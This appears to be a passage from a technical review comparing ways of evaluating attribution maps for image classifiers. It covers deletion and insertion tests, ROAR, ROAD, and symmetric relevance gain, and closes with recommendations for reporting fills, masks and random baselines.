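Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant fill for deletion and a blurred copy of the photo for insertion. They chose blur for insertion because it avoided false objects, such as the balloon mentioned earlier, and gave every method a higher score. For deletion they wanted to "fool the classifier as quickly as possible", and blurring small regions didn't do that. But a fill can fool a classifier without removing the evidence it relies on. For example, a network that classifies scattered black squares as a crossword puzzle is fooled quickly whatever the squares cover.

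If insertion and deletion use the same fill, revealing the 30% of pixels ranked most important on a filled canvas gives exactly the same image as hiding the other 70% of the photo. Insertion then produces the same images as deletion with the least important pixels removed first. In the RISE benchmark, the two tests differ in both order and fill, so when a method does well on one and badly on the other, either difference could be the cause.

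Brunke and colleagues compared a RISE map with a Grad-CAM map on a photo of a flamingo by removing pixels from the most important down. RISE scored better when they replaced the pixels with blur, but changing only the fill, to the near-grey value that RISE itself uses, put Grad-CAM ahead. Grad-CAM also scored better when they kept the blur but removed the least important pixels first.

They add that Grad-CAM beat RISE on a photo of a chimpanzee and lost to it on a photo of a beacon, with the same fill. Both results can hold, since each method may explain a different photo better. The scores also aren't normalised. A photo that starts at a confidence of 0.9 can fall further than one that starts at 0.4, so it counts for more in an average.

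### Why the best map depends on the fill

A single flamingo image shows only that a reversal can happen. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on over 2,000 ImageNet photos, and the ranking changed greatly depending on the fill.

They also prove that the best map depends on the fill even for a linear model. For example, suppose the output is a + 3b, with a = 5 and b = 1. Setting a to zero changes the output by 5, and setting b to zero changes it by 3. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by 0.5 on average for a and by 1.5 for b. So a matters more under the zero fill and b matters more under noise. In their proof, RISE, integrated gradients, hiding one feature at a time, and the gradient multiplied by the input are the best methods under the zero fill. The plain gradient and its smoothed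 version, SmoothGrad, are the best under added noise.

One ranking orders features by what they contribute to the output, and the other by how sensitive the output is to them, so neither is wrong. Users can't choose between them with a deletion score, because the choice of fill already determines which ranking scores better.

Insertion rankings changed much less than deletion rankings across the 11 fills that Picard and colleagues tried. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. They suggest that insertion favours whichever map brings the image back into distribution in the fewest steps. That could produce a stable ranking under every fill without measuring what the network used on the original photo.

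### Random maps that do as well as real ones

The simplest check on a deletion test is to include a random map. Jain and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, where they blacked out patches, and a vision transformer, where they dropped the patches' tokens. For each network, they removed the patches ranked highest by each of four maps: the network's own LIME map, a LIME map from the same architecture trained with another random seed, a LIME map from the other architecture, and a random map.

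As one would hope, deleting what the transformer's own map marked as important changed its predictions soonest, followed by deletion using its twin's map, while the ResNet's map and the random one had little effect. On the ResNet, deletion changed predictions at roughly the same rate with all four maps, and a mask learned by Fong and Vedaldi's method did no better than a random one.

The ResNet's poor scores may reflect poor maps, because LIME also used black patches to make them. But the test is probably at fault too, because Balasubramanian and Feizi found that black patches can hurt a ResNet-50 more in random places than in the most salient ones.

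*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) separates two causes of the drop in confidence when pixels are deleted: the loss of the information in those pixels and the isolation of pixels from their neighbours. The pixels marked by a random map are scattered, so deleting them isolates more pixels than deleting those marked by a smooth map. A random map can therefore score better than a correct one because of its pattern. A fairer control would have the shape of a real map but no link to the photo being tested, such as a map made for a different photo.

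### ROAR and the cost of retraining

The retraining experiment with random pixels described earlier was a control for a larger test of attribution maps. Hooker and colleagues call this test ROAR, for remove and retrain:

1. Train a ResNet-50 and make an attribution map of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
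3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images and average their accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy after the top-ranked pixels are replaced indicates a better map. The study applied this test to 18 methods on three datasets, along with a second version that keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. The two versions together required 540 altered datasets. Two controls, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks edges, did not use the network.

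The table gives accuracy on ImageNet when only a tenth of the pixels remain. A good map should give high accuracy in the middle column and low accuracy in the right column. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

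| Ranking | Most important tenth kept | Least important tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60% | 63.53% |
| Sobel edges | 65.79% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 67.63% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 70.38% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.03% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 53.38% | 10.41% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the right-hand column, which gives scores after each method's top pixels are removed. Three popular methods did worse than random guessing on this test, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. This result made ROAR influential, but the ranking nearly reverses in the middle column, where the top pixels are kept. Guided backpropagation scores worst of all on removal but best when its top pixels are kept, while VarGrad drops from best to worst, ten points below random. Hooker and colleagues call keeping pixels an easier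 and less discriminating test. The scores do span a narrower range, but that doesn't explain why the ranking reverses.

### Grading the old network with a new one

Because ROAR retrains the network, it faces the earlier objection that the new network may use cues the old one ignored. If the new network can use other cues in place of the deleted one without losing accuracy, ROAR gives a correct map the same score as a useless one. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more generally that ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, more than how well it explains one model.

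Hooker and colleagues reply that when accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This seems too strong, because a program that outlined every bird without using the network would also make accuracy drop. Their two controls, random pixels and edges, wouldn't catch this because neither covers whole objects.

They illustrate the problem with an artificial example in which 16 features share a strong noise term and only four also carry a signal. They ranked the 12 features without signal first, which they regard as the worst possible map. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the bad map looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until those 12 features were gone.

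They present this as a reason to retrain. But a linear model fitted to such data uses the 12 features, because subtracting the noise they carry removes it from the other four. Deleting them brings the noise back, so the old model fails because it has lost features it used. A new model can learn to cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features with each other. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* calls such features suppressors and shows that deletion gives them credit. That credit is correct for someone asking what the model uses, but misleading for someone asking which features carry information about the answer on their own.

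### When the mask gives the class away

Another problem with retraining is that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions this in passing, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much it matters in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

In the simplest example, a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A correct map marks the object, which the test then paints over. The painted area is on the same side as the object was, so a retrained network can still infer the answer from it. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the correct map gets a very poor score.

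They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left-hand side determines how accurate the new network can be. The test is meant to measure only the first term on the right, which is the information the remaining pixels provide about the class once the mask is known. The second term is the information the mask provides by itself. The last term offsets part of the second term, but it is close to zero with a constant fill because the altered image shows where the mask was.

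The leak can be very large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photos in ten classes, using only the masks and no pixel values. With masks made by a smoothed version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete photos.

A leak raises accuracy whichever pixels are removed first. It makes a map look worse when the most important pixels are removed first, since accuracy should fall, and better when the least important are removed first, since accuracy should hold. Consistent with this, the smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked last of four versions when the most important pixels were removed first, and first when the least important were. Guided backpropagation shows the same pattern in the ROAR table, with high accuracy in both columns, as do Sobel edges to a lesser degree.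 Masks that trace outlines probably reveal the object in either order, though nobody in these experiments trained a network on the ImageNet masks alone.

### ROAD's less visible fill

To reduce the leak, Rong and colleagues use a fill that is harder to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.5 and the diagonal ones 0.8, the pixel gets 0.6. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the pattern.

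The table shows the rank correlation between different ways of grading the same eight attribution methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
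| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill, retraining hardly changes the ranking of attribution methods, so ROAD (remove and debias) omits it. Grading one method took 33 seconds, instead of 65 minutes with retraining. ROAD also tests the original network rather than a retrained one, which answers the main objection to ROAR (remove and retrain).

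The leak can't explain the whole improvement. Agreement between the two orders improved almost as much without retraining, and a network that was never retrained hasn't learned to infer classes from masks. The altered images were probably also more like the ones it was trained on.

Agreement also does not show that the rankings are right. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing alone brought the ROAR result for its own method's maps level with those of two smoother methods.

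The likely reason is that scattered pixels are easy to restore. In ROAR, a network can learn to guess them from their neighbours, and in ROAD, the fill itself estimates them that way. Removing a solid block takes away content that neither can recover. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels spread over the photo. Part of the two methods' large advantage may therefore come from the shape of their maps. Using a central blob as the map for every photo would be a useful control, since a centred box did well against FIDO's maps.

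### Adding the two orders together

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, keep the original network and the ordinary fills but combine the two orders of removal. They ranked six attribution methods and a random map on 100 ImageNet photos in 40 set-ups, using five fills, four feature sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. Removing the most important features first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first gave 23, so a researcher could probably find a set-up that favours a particular method.

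Much of the disagreement between the two removal orders has been traced to the score of the random map. Suppose a harsh fill gives a random map an average confidence of 0.2. Removing the most important features first can then lower the score by at most 0.2, while removing the least important first can raise it by up to 0.8. If a gentle fill gives a random score of 0.7, the first order can lower it by at most 0.7 and the second can raise it by at most 0.3. Each order can separate good maps from bad ones only when the fill leaves enough room between the random score and the limit in that direction.

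Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the score when the least important features are removed first minus the score when the most important are removed first. With a single fill, this equals the insertion score minus the deletion score. The random map's score cancels out, and the room for improvement is always 1. Across the 40 set-ups, SRG produced only seven different rankings, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods.

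This is a clear improvement that takes little extra computation, but when Picard and colleagues tested more methods and more fills, they found that SRG rankings still depend on the fill. Because SRG is a single number, it would also hide that RISE won in one order and Grad-CAM in the other on the flamingo photo with blur as the fill.

Blücher and colleagues also measured how much a map gains from using the same fill as the test. Their test used a standard image-processing routine to fill the deleted regions from the surrounding pixels. Shapley values had an SRG of 0.47 with that fill and 0.40 with the worst-matching one. The next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, had 0.35. Shapley values stayed ahead even with the worst-matching fill, but the mismatch lowered their SRG by 0.07, more than their remaining lead of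 0.05.

### Fills designed for the test

Picard and colleagues instead look for a fill that removes information without producing strange images. They found a tradeoff between these two goals among existing fills. Filling the region with generated content doesn't solve this, because the generator can put back the evidence that a correct map marked, such as the snow around a husky.

Their own fill is an image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros, which leaves the final layer with no evidence for any class. The image is different for each network. It achieved a better trade-off between information and strangeness than the other fills, but partly because of how they measured the two. They measured information by the network's class scores and strangeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features, and setting those features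 to zero limits both. This result doesn't show that the fill grades maps more accurately, and a photo partly covered with it can still contain artificial edges.

Artificial images avoid the need for a fill. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) presents a dataset of synthetic birds from which whole parts, such as a beak, can be removed while leaving a coherent image. This allows a cleaner test of what a network uses, but a method that works well for networks trained on cartoon-like birds may do worse on photos.

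### What a careful comparison should report

The 2026 audit of industrial inspection described earlier shows why a deletion score means little by itself. In that audit, a blank product photo still seemed to get a confidence near 1. If a photo made entirely of fill gets a confidence that high, no ranking of pixels can score well on deletion. Insertion scores would be near 1 for every map, and SRG would be near 0.

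A comparison of attribution methods should therefore report at least the following:

- **The fill**, for both the maps and the test, along with the model's output on an input made entirely of fill. If that output still favours the class, the test has little room to work.
- **The mask distribution**, including the size of the features, the keep probability and the order of removal. In Blücher and colleagues' experiments, the number of features was at least as good a predictor of the ranking as the fill.
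- **The number of samples**, meaning both masks per map and inputs tested, with the variation between random seeds.
- **A random map**, and preferably also a map with a realistic shape that ignores the model, such as one borrowed from another photo.
- **Results under several fills**, listed separately. An average would hide a reversal, which may be the most important finding.

Some of this evaluation can become routine with shared benchmarks. Earlier studies rarely used the same settings, so *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, by Duan, Li and colleagues, presents Meta-Rank, an open platform that compares eight methods on six architectures and four datasets.

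The original RISE benchmark meets only part of this list. It reports the fills, the number of masks and the variation between runs, but it has no random map and uses only one fill per test. On ResNet50, the insertion score minus the deletion score is 0.619 for RISE and 0.572 for LIME, a lead of about 0.05 for RISE. Blücher and colleagues got a larger difference by changing only the fill used to make Shapley maps. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but RISE's lead is small enough to be worth rechecking with other fills.
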